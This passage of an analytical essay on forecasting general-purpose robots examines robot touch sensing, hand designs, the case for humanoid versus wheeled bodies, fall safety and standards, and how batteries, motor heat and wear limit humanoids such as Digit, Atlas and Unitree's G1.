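Even robots that rely on cameras have done better than Brooks implied. He singled out two of Holson's chores, cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand and hanging up a dress shirt, to show how far robots had to go. Three months later, a robot with simple grippers had done the first, but nobody had claimed the medal for the second.

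### Brock's reply

A roboticist commented under the essay as "Oliver". He is apparently Oliver Brock, who develops soft robot hands in Berlin. He noticed instead that the woman in the match videos, who had relied on touch all her life, took only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without it. He is sure that with more practice she would have become about as good with numb fingertips as with normal ones.

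That last part is a guess, since the video stops after one match. Another commenter mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and now lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He said that without touch, nobody could reach into a bag pocket they can't see into and pull out the right object, and that factory workers do that sort of thing all the time.

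Brock also argues that a soft hand needs less information. Suppose a stiff finger pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre it is pressed. If it closes one millimetre too far, it presses 10 newtons too hard, which is almost three times the force each finger needs to hold a full can of cola. A soft finger that pushes back with 0.2 newtons per millimetre would press only 0.2 newtons too hard. These numbers are invented, but the principle is general. Brock says his group has dozens of videos of a soft hand handling objects for long periods, despite disturbances, without any sensors.

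The light-bulb experiment supports him to some extent, because the controller that Li and colleagues trained didn't use touch either. It used the angles of the hand's joints, and a motion-capture system supplied the object's position. But most kitchens don't have motion capture, and an ordinary camera often can't see an object that the fingers are wrapped around.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentioned that a robot hand might also make up for a weaker sense of touch by combining a pressure sensor with infrared. Self-driving cars do something similar when they add lidar and radar to cameras that are worse than human eyes.

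Brock agrees with Brooks that dexterous robots will eventually need sensing, and says he agrees with the rest of the essay "wholeheartedly". They disagree about what the match videos show. Taking four times as long would be bad for a human worker but less so for a robot, which can make up most of the difference by working 20 hours a day. Brooks told another commenter that his argument isn't about speed, and that robots trained in the current way won't be able to learn these tasks at all. If so, the video is weak evidence for his argument, because the woman did light the match.

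Researchers who work on touch are not very optimistic about quick progress. At the Humanoids Summit in December 2025, where people often mentioned Brooks's essay, Cosima du Pasquier said that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb" (O'Brien, 2025, *‘The question is really just how long it will take’*). A week earlier, she had founded a company that gives robots a sense of touch, so she had reason both to stress the problem and to make it sound solvable.

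### Comparing hands

The hand that Moravec admired in 1991 had nine controlled joints. Research hands now have many more. The table lists their degrees of freedom, the number of ways a hand's parts can move. Makers sometimes include joints that can't move separately, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| Hand | Fingers | Degrees of freedom | Use in 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | A little over 20, without the wrist | |
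| SharpaWave | 5 | 22 | Turned a cylinder and a block in the hand, each in 80% of attempts |
| LeapHand | 4 | 16 | Did the same in 60% of attempts with the cylinder and 73% with the block |
| DH-5-6 | 5 | 16 | Held a spoon to scoop salt, rice and soybeans |
| Robotiq 2F-85 | 2 jaws | 1 | Handled towels, pens, cups and boxes |

The SharpaWave hand has about as many degrees of freedom as a human hand, so a shortage of joints is no longer the main problem. In experiments by Li and colleagues, better control software helped far more than extra joints. The 22-joint hand did somewhat better than the 16-joint hand when both used the same controller, but it almost always failed without that controller.

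Simple grippers are strong enough for most household objects. The Robotiq gripper squeezes with 10 to 140 newtons, according to *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), while most adults can pinch with 50 to 100. The arm can be a tighter limit than the grip. The arms in that study had a maximum payload of 3.5 kg, so one of them couldn't lift a 10-litre bucket of water.

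Counting sensors is less informative. The touch sensor that Kota and colleagues used is a small camera that films a soft pad as it deforms. It has far more pixels than a fingertip has receptors, but it takes only 30 pictures a second, so it can't follow vibrations faster than 15 cycles a second. Human skin can detect vibrations of several hundred cycles a second, which help people notice when something is slipping.

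The biggest weakness of today's robot hands may be that they wear out too quickly. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hands are still two-jaw grippers, which date from the mid-1960s, and the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of them. A robot that picks up 90 boxes an hour for 20 hours a day closes its hand 657,000 times a year. If its fingers wore out after 100,000 grips, it would need a new hand about every eight weeks. Musk gave durability as one of the reasons for the latest delay to Optimus.

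Cotra says she would want to know why robots don't have good hands. If someone could build a great one for $100 million, companies could probably bring the cost down with practice, but her forecast is more doubtful if nobody knows how to build one at any price. The SharpaWave results suggest that existing hands can do a lot more than their software usually allows, but 15 attempts per task are too few to show how long such a hand would last.

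### A robot with touch at work

In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, which it called its first robot with a sense of touch. The arm already stows items on warehouse shelves and picks them off. Aaron Parness, an Amazon director of applied science, told the company's news site that industrial robots are typically "numb and dumb". If they hit something unexpectedly, they either make an emergency stop or smash through it, often without detecting the contact.

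Amazon keeps its stock in fabric-covered pods. The fabric gives way when a robot pushes against it (Fortune, 2025), so a robot without touch could easily push straight through. Amazon's Vulcan robot has sensors that measure when it makes contact and how hard it is pushing, so it can stop before it does any damage.

Amazon says its Vulcan robot can handle about 75% of the items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its workers', according to The Robot Report. That figure doesn't measure how often Vulcan succeeds with those items. At launch, Vulcan was working at two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg (Chain Store Age's *Amazon debuts its first-ever warehouse robot — 'Vulcan' — with a sense of touch*). Amazon has 175 fulfilment centres worldwide, according to Fortune.

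Vulcan supports Brooks's view that robots need touch for some jobs that look simple. It also shows that a robot can do useful work by sensing force, without anything like the 17,000 receptors of a human hand. But Amazon needed touch for only one kind of job, it chose the shelves, and workers nearby could handle the other 25% of items. A home robot would have to handle those items too.

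## Does a general-purpose robot need a human shape?

Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary arm that looks nothing like a person. Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics are betting on humanoids, which they hope can take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace. Brooks calls this making robots "plug compatible" with humans. The plan matters for forecasts because a two-legged robot can fall on someone, a problem that the makers of most other robots don't have to solve.

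### The case for the human shape

People designed stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers for their own bodies. A robot of about the same size and shape should be able to use them, whereas wheels can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is 1.81 metres tall and can reach up to 2.2 metres, so it fits the aisles and shelves that workers already use, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026). Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for building sites and mines, where it could replace people near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery.

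The second argument is that a general-purpose humanoid could be cheaper because a single design would sell in larger numbers. Figure's chief executive contrasts millions of kinds of specialised robot with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". If a robot costs a hypothetical $100 million to design, that adds $100,000 to the price of each robot when the company sells a thousand, but only $100 when it sells a million. Some current prices fit this argument. Rivière and Denain give $13,500 for Unitree's G1 humanoid and $20,000 for 1X's Neo, but an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes from containers, a job neither humanoid could do.

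Figure also argues that a humanoid can learn more easily from videos of people, because it sees the world from a similar viewpoint and its joints move in similar ways. A machine with one arm and a suction cup would have to translate their actions into very different movements.

The arguments about cost and video support human-like arms much more than legs. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base could learn from a video of someone chopping carrots as well as a walking robot could, and a company could mass-produce it for as many kitchens. Even the arms may not need human-like hands. Physical Intelligence won its medals in Holson's contest with simple grippers, and Generalist gets around the difference between human and robot hands by recording people working with grippers. Digit 5 itself can swap between a paddle, a pincer, a claw and a five-fingered hand.

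Buildings are a better argument for legs, but the strength of that argument depends on the type of building. Rivière and Denain think humanoids have an advantage in homes because they fit spaces made for people. They found that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work.

### Wheels, fixed arms and a helper

Wheels are cheaper to design and make than legs, and a robot on a wide enough base stays upright when its power fails. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in the base to lower their centre of mass. Suppose such a robot stands still, holding a 23 kg box 80 cm in front of its centre, and its front wheels are 30 cm in front of its centre. It won't tip over if the rest of it weighs more than about 38 kg (23 × 0.5 / 0.3), which is easy to arrange.

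For many jobs, even wheels are unnecessary. A reader of Understanding AI commented that an arm bolted to the floor can draw power from the wall, takes up less space, and is simpler to build and repair. Lee says that for most tasks, a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, and a person only has to put the box of parts next to it so that it doesn't need to walk. Stretch, for example, seems to unload boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right container first.

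A missing body part can still limit what a robot can do. Loki Robotics has a wheeled robot that can take the lift and carry a rubbish bag out of a building, but it can't close the bag because it has only one arm.

Companies can also change the work to suit the machine instead of building a better robot hand. Brooks gives the example of warehouse robots, where suction cups are now common and soft packaging has developed alongside them, so that a robot can pick up a soft package more quickly and easily with suction than in any other way. Such changes are harder in a home, where the owner would have to buy new crockery or move the furniture, and harder still on a building site, which changes every day.

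David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, argues that copying the human body also copies its weaknesses. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, he calls the body an evolutionary compromise and points out that a system's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of getting through a month without failing, an arm with six joints has a 99.4% chance, but a humanoid with 70 joints has only a 93% chance. Brandt says a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, which looks much too high, since even two of the 22-joint SharpaWave hands would account for only 44. His company makes robot arms, so he has a reason to dislike humanoids. But the multiplication is right, and a company that sells humanoids has to make each joint more reliable to match the reliability of an arm.

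Brooks thinks the case for humanoids depends on their hands. Customers would put up with the extra trouble of a human-shaped machine if it could take on any job, but to do that it would need to handle objects as well as a person does.

### What happens when the motors stop

If a conventional robot arm does something dangerous, a worker can press the emergency stop, which cuts the power. Cutting power to a walking robot makes it fall over. Most of today's legged robots stay up only because their motors constantly correct their balance, so a flat battery, an overheated motor or a loose cable can also make them fall.

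Agility found a fault in robots that had been working for customers for some time. When one of them crouched, a leg would fail and the robot would fall over, but it worked perfectly once someone stood it up again. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing. Crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. This happened only after thousands of steps, so a test lasting an afternoon would not have found it.

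Brooks argues that the way humanoid robots walk makes a fall especially dangerous. People's legs are springy, with tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next, but most humanoids are stiff. When they start to lose balance, powerful motors pump energy into the legs to correct it. If the correction works, the legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, the heavy, metal legs may swing freely and hit whatever is nearby.

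Brooks argues that a full-sized humanoid robot is more than twice as dangerous as a half-sized one. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and so its mass, by 8, which gives it 8 times as much kinetic energy at the same speed. He adds that the factor may be higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold. The larger robot therefore needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

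The energy released in a fall grows even faster with size. It equals mass times gravity times the height the robot's centre of mass drops (*mgh*), so doubling every length multiplies the mass by 8, the height by 2 and the energy by 16. The table shows this energy for Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg, and for an imaginary half-sized copy, assuming that each robot's centre of mass starts halfway up its body and drops to the floor.

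| | Half-sized copy | Digit 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.9 m | 1.81 m | 2 |
| Mass | 16 kg | 129 kg | 8 |
| Energy when moving at 5 km/h | 16 joules | 124 joules | 8 |
| Energy released in a fall | 71 joules | 1,140 joules | 16 |

The small robot's fall would release about as much energy as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from one metre, and Digit 5's fall about as much as the same ball dropped from 17 metres. A person standing nearby would receive only part of this energy, since much of it would go into the floor and the robot. In the table, a full-sized robot releases about nine times as much energy in a fall as it has at walking pace, so falling is a bigger danger than bumping into people. A wheeled robot of the same weight can still bump into someone, but it is much less likely to fall on them.

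Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking. He was once far too close to a Digit when it fell, and says he hasn't dared go near a walking one since. He doesn't explain how he chose the distance, but a robot 1.8 metres tall with its arms out could reach well over 2 metres as it fell, and it might stumble a step first. Anyone who followed his advice couldn't have a walking robot help them out of bed or share a typical kitchen with it, since a circle with a 3-metre radius covers 28 square metres, more than many kitchens do.

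There is little evidence about how often such falls hurt people. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that humanoid makers told the *Wall Street Journal* they knew of no serious injury or death, though one robot had kicked a small child during a performance in China. This record offers limited reassurance because most large humanoids have so far worked behind barriers, away from people.

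### How Agility and 1X respond

A commenter on Brooks's essay who seems to speak for Agility said that motors can now imitate the springs Agility once built into its robots' legs, and that keeping a robot in an enclosure is normal in industry. The commenter also called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time needed to develop a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial workplace. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative "until they are not".

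Agility says in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because a communication failure could make the robot fall. They later put a separate safety computer inside the robot. If the main software fails or makes a bad decision, this computer can bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

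Even so, every Digit that Agility had deployed with customers before the new model worked behind barriers, which limits how many a customer can use. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

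Digit 5 will have sensors and AI software to detect people. If someone comes too close, it can move around them, stop or sit down. Sitting is a sensible way to reduce the danger of a fall, since a robot already near the floor has little energy left to release. But the robot has to detect the person in time, and someone walking at 5 km/h covers 3 metres in about two seconds. It also needs working legs to sit down, so a sudden failure is harmless only if everyone is still far enough away. A robot that sits down whenever someone walks past will also get little work done in a busy aisle.

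Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally by the end of that year. If it does, the commenter's 24 months, counted from September 2025, will have been about right. Agility is promising "cooperative" safety, meaning people and robots can work in the same area at a safe distance. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, who worked for Agility, distinguishes this from "collaborative" safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. Carrying a sofa together or helping someone in the shower requires collaborative safety. Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company has solved cooperative safety, but customers haven't yet been able to check this.

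By the end of 2026, 1X wants to put legged robots into homes, where keeping a safe distance is much harder, so it has made its robot light and "compliant", meaning that it gives way when it hits something. Halving the mass halves the energy of a fall, and a body that gives way lowers the average force by spreading the blow over a longer distance. If 100 joules go into a person's shoulder over 1 cm, the average force is 10,000 newtons, but over 5 cm it is 2,000. However, a light robot has trouble lifting heavy loads, which makes it harder for it to help an elderly person stand up. 1X has excluded families with young children from this year's tests, so it evidently doesn't consider the safety problem solved.

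The German company Neura has a different solution for its 80 kg humanoid. If a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. The fall releases just as much energy, but most of it goes straight down instead of towards anyone standing nearby.

### Standards for robots that balance

Companies that buy industrial robots usually want evidence that the machines meet a recognised safety standard, but there isn't one yet for walking robots. According to the proposal for a new standard at ISO, the international standards organisation, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. Wheeled industrial robots do have a standard, at least in the United States. It has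 three parts, the last of which dates from 2026, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs, wheels or arms doesn't matter, so the standard will apply to a robot that balances on two wheels but not to one that stands safely on four. A committee was reviewing a draft in 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and aimed to publish the standard around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026)).

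The new standard won't settle much for homes because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installing the robots safely, will come later. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as the one for service robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while few dealt with standards, which were lagging behind the technology.

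ISO standards are voluntary, so companies don't have to wait for this one. But Franklin points out that they have little choice if customers or regulators ask for certification. In Europe, new machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide for a French trade magazine, looked at five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. A company can still sell a walking robot in Europe if it shows by other means that the robot is safe, and Agility expects Digit 5 to qualify. Showing this takes more work than following a published standard, and is probably harder for a small company.

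Jack Clark's date for two-legged robots working alongside tradespeople, April 2028, is about a month before the standard is due to be published. He could still be right, since a few robots on a few building sites would be enough, but large numbers by then would be surprising.

### How much the shape changes the date

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three advances a 50% chance of arriving by 2035: software that can learn most manual jobs, hands that are good and durable enough, and legged robots that are safe among people. If a general-purpose robot has to be humanoid, it needs all three, and the chance of getting them all is 12.5%, assuming they are independent. If a wheeled robot counts, it needs only the first two, and the chance doubles to 25%. The three are probably linked, since more money or better AI would help with all of them, so the difference would be smaller.

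If narrow machines count too, robots have already reached some of the milestones. Customers pay for robots that pick warehouse items, fold towels and haul rock, and none of these robots needs a human shape. Levine's forecast for a robot that runs a household doesn't mention legs, so a wheeled robot in a single-story house could fulfill it.

Legs seem necessary for only a minority of jobs, mainly those with stairs, ladders or rough ground. Lee lists logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables among the work that will be hard to automate. A humanoid isn't obviously the best machine for any of these. A small robot on tracks, for example, would fit into a crawl space better than a person does. But developing a separate machine for each job is the expense a general-purpose body is supposed to avoid.

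Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts, repairing the robot or unloading a self-driving truck. If people did only 1% of each job, the same workforce could in principle produce a hundred times as much. People would still be indispensable, and they would have to be where the work is, so a mine in Chile that needs someone for the last 1% would need that person in Chile. The last 1% of the work now done by the world's three and a half billion workers would still fill 35 million full-time jobs.

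That is why Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". If companies make rapid progress in robotics but build very few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If employers can replace workers with humanoids in a growing share of jobs, he can imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

Cotra accepts that the last few tasks may require humanoids or something more exotic, but she would count automation by any kind of machine. She wants someone to list every step in producing AI, from mining to power stations, and to track how many people each step still needs. She also expects general-purpose robots to do the harder steps eventually, much as language models took over many tasks at once after decades of narrow programs for chess or arithmetic.

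Cotra and Lee could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If by 2030 specialised machines have halved the number of people working in chip factories and mines, but hardly anyone has bought a humanoid, each would see support for their own forecast. Cotra's measure suits self-sufficient AI better, because the milestone depends on how many people are still needed, and that is what she counts. But Lee has a good reason not to extrapolate from it. Going from a thousand workers to ten may be much easier than going from ten to none, because the last ten do whatever the machines couldn't.

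The number of humanoids is a rather poor early warning of robots replacing people, though. Unitree's sales, mostly for research and demonstrations, can grow without the robots replacing anyone. And a wheeled robot with two good arms, which isn't a humanoid in the usual sense, could do many of the odd jobs that Lee thinks will be left for people.

### When a humanoid has wheels

A general-purpose robot without a human shape might still be called a humanoid. Brooks predicts that over the next fifteen years companies will give "humanoids" wheels instead of feet, then one, two or three arms, with grippers or suction cups as often as fingers. Some will have eyes in their hands, or near the crotch to watch the ground. People will still call them humanoids, he says, and will mostly forget today's designs. He has seen the meanings of other terms change in this way. A flying car used to be a car that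 could also fly, but now the term usually means an electric aircraft that can't drive on a road. A self-driving car used to mean one that needed no human control, but people remotely monitor today's self-driving cars.

The meaning of "humanoid" has already begun to change, and Brooks has contributed by using the word for Baxter and Sawyer, robots his previous company sold. Neither had legs, and Sawyer had only one arm. Franklin says the industry can't agree on a definition, which is partly why the ISO standard doesn't use the word. In Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Wise asks whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms, and whether it can have wheels.

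This is a problem for anyone who forecasts numbers of humanoids. Researchers at Morgan Stanley and Bank of America both project a billion by 2050. If "humanoid" comes to include any mobile machine with an arm, the world could reach that number without anyone having made a walking robot safe. Someone who bet against the forecast because they doubted that walking robots could be made safe would then lose, even if they were right about walking robots. Lee's canary has the same weakness, because a change in marketing could make humanoids appear to be taking off.

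Brooks's predictions could also become harder to judge. Suppose that in 2036, when he expects humanoids' dexterity to still be pathetic, the most dexterous robot on the market has wheels, three arms and touch sensors. He may be wrong if it counts as a humanoid, but otherwise he may be right even though the robot can do everything he doubted. One of his readers instead expects companies to adopt the changes that critics asked for and then claim to have proved the critics wrong.

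Forecasters can avoid most of this by describing what the robot must do. Whether "a humanoid works in 100,000 homes" comes true depends on what counts as a humanoid. A forecast could instead say "a robot in 100,000 homes carries a full laundry basket up a flight of stairs, with the family at home and no remote operator", which a robot of any shape could fulfill.

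## How much do energy, heat and wear limit robots?

To match a person, a robot that can carry a laundry basket upstairs must still be able to do it later that day and a year later. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee imagines a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. He says a human body can work for 10 to 30 years.

His comparison combines four limits that affect forecasts very differently: the cost of electricity, the amount of energy a robot can carry, the heat its motors must get rid of, and the wear on its parts.

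### Cheap electricity, heavy batteries

A robot that draws 500 watts uses half a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity an hour, which costs 5 cents at an assumed industrial price of 10 cents per kWh. A worker paid $20 an hour costs 400 times as much, so the cost of electricity would hardly matter even if the robot drew ten times the power.

Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.8 kWh, so the robot uses more energy in one shift than a person does in a day. People also store energy far more densely. A kilogram of body fat holds about 9 kWh, compared with about 0.25 kWh for a kilogram of good lithium-ion cells. The robot would need 16 kg of cells for its shift, plus a case, wiring and fire protection.

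Some current humanoids use less than 500 watts. The table shows each robot's average power, calculated as battery capacity divided by advertised running time. The data come from Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* for the Figure 03, Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) for the G1, and the repair site iFixit for 1X's Neo.

| Robot | Battery | Running time | Average power | Full batteries per eight-hour shift |
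|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 0.42 kWh | About 2 hours | 210 watts | 4 |
| 1X Neo | 0.84 kWh | 4 hours | 210 watts | 2 |
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 watts | 1.6 |

The G1 and the Neo draw 6 or 7 watts per kilogram of body weight. At 6 watts, with cells that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram, enough cells for eight hours would make up 19% of a robot's weight (6 × 8 / 250), and enough for 24 hours would make up 58%. A battery that lasts a whole shift is therefore feasible, but one that lasts all day and night isn't. Figure says it has raised the energy density of its batteries by 94% over three generations. Part of that gain came from a one-time change, replacing bulky modules in a backpack with a pack inside the torso.

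A robot that can change its own battery doesn't need a bigger one to work almost continuously. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives the 90 kg Atlas humanoid a battery life of four hours, or two with heavy lifting. Atlas swaps its battery in three minutes, and an empty battery charges in 1.5 hours. If energy were the only limit, one spare battery would give Atlas a duty cycle (the share of time it can work) of 99%, or 98% with heavy lifting. Waiting at the charger instead would lower that to 73%, or 57% with heavy lifting.

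Agility's Digit does stop to charge, and it works two hours for every hour of charging, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. That allows 16 hours of work a day, rather than the 20 that Rivière and Denain assumed. On that schedule, a robot a third as fast as a person would do as much work in a week as a person does in 37 hours, slightly less than a full-time job.

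A fixed arm plugged into the wall avoids these breaks. Batteries are a bigger problem for a robot cutting trees on a hillside, because somebody would have to bring it charged ones or a generator.

### What walking costs

Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, *E*/(*mgd*), which is the energy used divided by the product of weight (mass times gravity) and distance travelled. The units cancel, so the same measure works for a person and a truck. A 70 kg person who burns 50 kilocalories per kilometre, a rough figure for walking, has a cost of transport of about 0.3.

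In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a G1 walked forwards at 1.2 metres a second. If a 35 kg G1 draws its average of 210 watts at that speed, its cost of transport is about 0.5. Over 10 km, more than many workers walk in a shift, it would use 0.5 kWh. Matching a person's efficiency would save 0.2 kWh. That much electricity costs 2 cents and takes just under a kilogram of battery to store.

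Wheels need even less energy. On a hard floor, rolling resistance is perhaps 2% of a robot's weight, so pushing a 35 kg robot at the same speed takes only about 8 watts. But a robot's computer and electronics draw power even when it stands still, so in *X2-N* (2026), engineers testing a humanoid with both legs and wheels first measured its consumption while standing. The robot also rolls with its knees bent, and its leg motors use power to hold that posture.

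### Why holding a box heats a motor

An electric motor's turning force depends on the current in its copper windings, which resist the current and heat up. The heat is *P* = *I*²*R*, where *I* is the current and *R* the resistance. Doubling the force takes twice the current and produces four times the heat. When an arm holds a box still, the motor does no mechanical work, so all the power it draws turns into heat.

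Crouching causes the same problem. A robot with straight legs rests most of its weight on its frame, but when it crouches, its knee motors have to hold the weight up. If each knee supports half the weight of a 35 kg robot, acting 20 cm horizontally from the joint, it must produce about 34 newton-metres of torque (17.5 × 9.81 × 0.2). That is more than a quarter of the maximum knee torque Unitree gives for the stronger version of the G1, and the motor has to sustain it for as long as the robot crouches.

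In *TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project at Stanford and Simon Fraser University, a G1 robot copied a person's whole-body movements. It could lift boxes off the floor, kick a football and dance a waltz. But its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially in tasks that involved crouching, and the team had to let it cool between tests. Most of the system's failures came from unreliable hardware.

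A robot's motors can overheat when they hold a load without moving. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a disaster-response robot that could overheat and fall if it paused on the stairs with one leg lifted. Because of this risk, its team skipped the stairs on the first run of a competition, even though it had 26 minutes left. *The Open Ant* (2026) isolated the effect by putting a heavy load on a small robot and making its motors strain without moving. After about half an hour, one knee motor reached its 72°C limit and shut down.

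Deniz, Vega and Parsons (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, modelled the power used by one of the robot's arms. They found that resistance in the motor windings was the biggest loss at the elbow and one shoulder joint, while friction was the biggest at the other five joints.

Gears can reduce the heat a lot. If they multiply a motor's force by 100 instead of 10, the same motor needs a tenth of the current to hold a load and produces a hundredth of the heat. Unitree instead uses large motors with low gear ratios, usually under 20 to 1. Knuhtsen and colleagues say this type of gearbox can be up to 80% cheaper than the high-ratio type many competitors use. It also lets a joint give way more easily when the robot hits something. The larger motors make up for some of the missing gearing, but those in early G1s had to carry so much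 current that the robots often overheated.

An industrial arm can have bigger motors or extra cooling. A life-sized humanoid has less room for either if it is to keep human proportions and weight, as *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024) points out.

### The G1's rest breaks

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how the G1 has improved at carrying light boxes. Later that month, Knuhtsen gave less favourable numbers in an interview with Schneider in *The Robots Are Here*.

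| G1 carrying a light box | Work | Rest | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SemiAnalysis article | 2–3 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 3–9% |
| 2026, SemiAnalysis article | 10–15 minutes | 5–10 minutes | 50–67%, according to the article |
| 2026, Knuhtsen's interview | 5–10 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 33–50% |

SemiAnalysis had no data from controlled endurance tests and wrote enthusiastically about Unitree. But even the worst 2026 figure is several times better than the best 2024 figure. Unitree achieved this without a breakthrough. It seems to have shaped the magnets for smoother motion, packed more copper into the windings and added a cooling system around the pelvis.

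Owners can also modify their robots to run farther. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes preparing a G1 for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. At first, the robot ran about 50 metres before its motors cut out and it fell. The team trained it to run with less torque at the hips, added metal plates to carry heat away from the motors, and wrote software to slow it down if the electronics driving any motor passed 120°C. It then finished the 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds, and the electronics peaked at 119°C.

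Only seven of the 35 robots finished, and this one came last of the seven. It had run 30 times as far as it could before the changes, which added only 1.5 kg, including a new camera and computer. Heat still limited its speed in every race. It took 24.3 seconds to run 100 metres, nearly three times as long as the fastest robot at the Games. The team notes that a robot that won a half marathon used liquid cooling and gears designed for running.

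Understanding AI says it is unclear how much of the overheating problem is specific to Unitree. Researchers buy many of its G1 robots, so their faults are better known, and Unitree keeps costs low, which may make the problem worse. More expensive robots probably have a milder version of the problem. Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly but only 30 kg repeatedly. If current rises in proportion to the load, lifting 50 kg produces 2.8 times as much heat as lifting 30 kg, which may be one reason the limit for repeated lifting is lower.

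A customer can also keep work going during the rest breaks by buying more robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the G1's current price as $27,300, so three robots taking turns would cost $81,900. Spread over two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, for two years, that is about $10 an hour. Overheating would then raise the cost of using a cheap robot, but it would not rule it out for light work. Taking turns doesn't help, though, when a single load is too heavy for the robot's motors.

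### When the parts wear out

Resting a motor cools it but doesn't repair a worn bearing. Parts other than the motor can also fail. Agility's robots fell because a circuit board flexed and a cable came loose, a fault that years of motor testing would not have revealed.

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Atlas has 56 joints. If each joint averaged five years between failures, and the joints failed independently at a constant rate, a joint would fail about every 33 days on average. For the whole robot to average a year between joint failures, each joint would have to average 56 years.

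Some published figures give a rough idea of how long humanoids last. Unitree's warranty covers the basic G1 for eight months and the developer version for 18. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume a two-year working life and a service contract at 15% of the price, compared with 5–10% for typical industrial equipment. None of these figures is a measured time between failures. Warranty length also depends on how much risk a company will accept, and SemiAnalysis considers the two-year assumption conservative.

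Lee argues that a robot won't be economically viable if its elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. He accepts that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think anyone can forecast repairability the same way.

Whether weekly breakdowns are affordable depends on the robot's price and where it is repaired. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a G1's parts cost $8,976 and that actuators account for 50–70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Over 29 joints, that averages $155 to $217 per joint. If each weekly repair required a $200 part and $80 of a technician's time, a robot working 112 hours a week would cost $2.50 an hour to repair. If the robot were three times slower than a person, repairs would cost $7.50 for each hour of human work it replaced, which is a lot but still less than a $20 hourly wage.

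If the robot had to go back to the factory, another $300 for shipping would raise repair costs to $15.50 per hour of human work, and the customer would need a second robot in the meantime. Lee is right about that case. He is also right about expensive robots, since at $2,000 per joint, even repairs on site would cost over $55 per hour of human work.

Companies are trying to avoid sending robots back to the factory for repairs. Boston Dynamics plans to certify customers to repair Atlas, and The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all its limbs can be replaced in under five minutes. Swapping a limb gets the robot back to work quickly, but someone still has to repair the damaged limb or pay for a new one.

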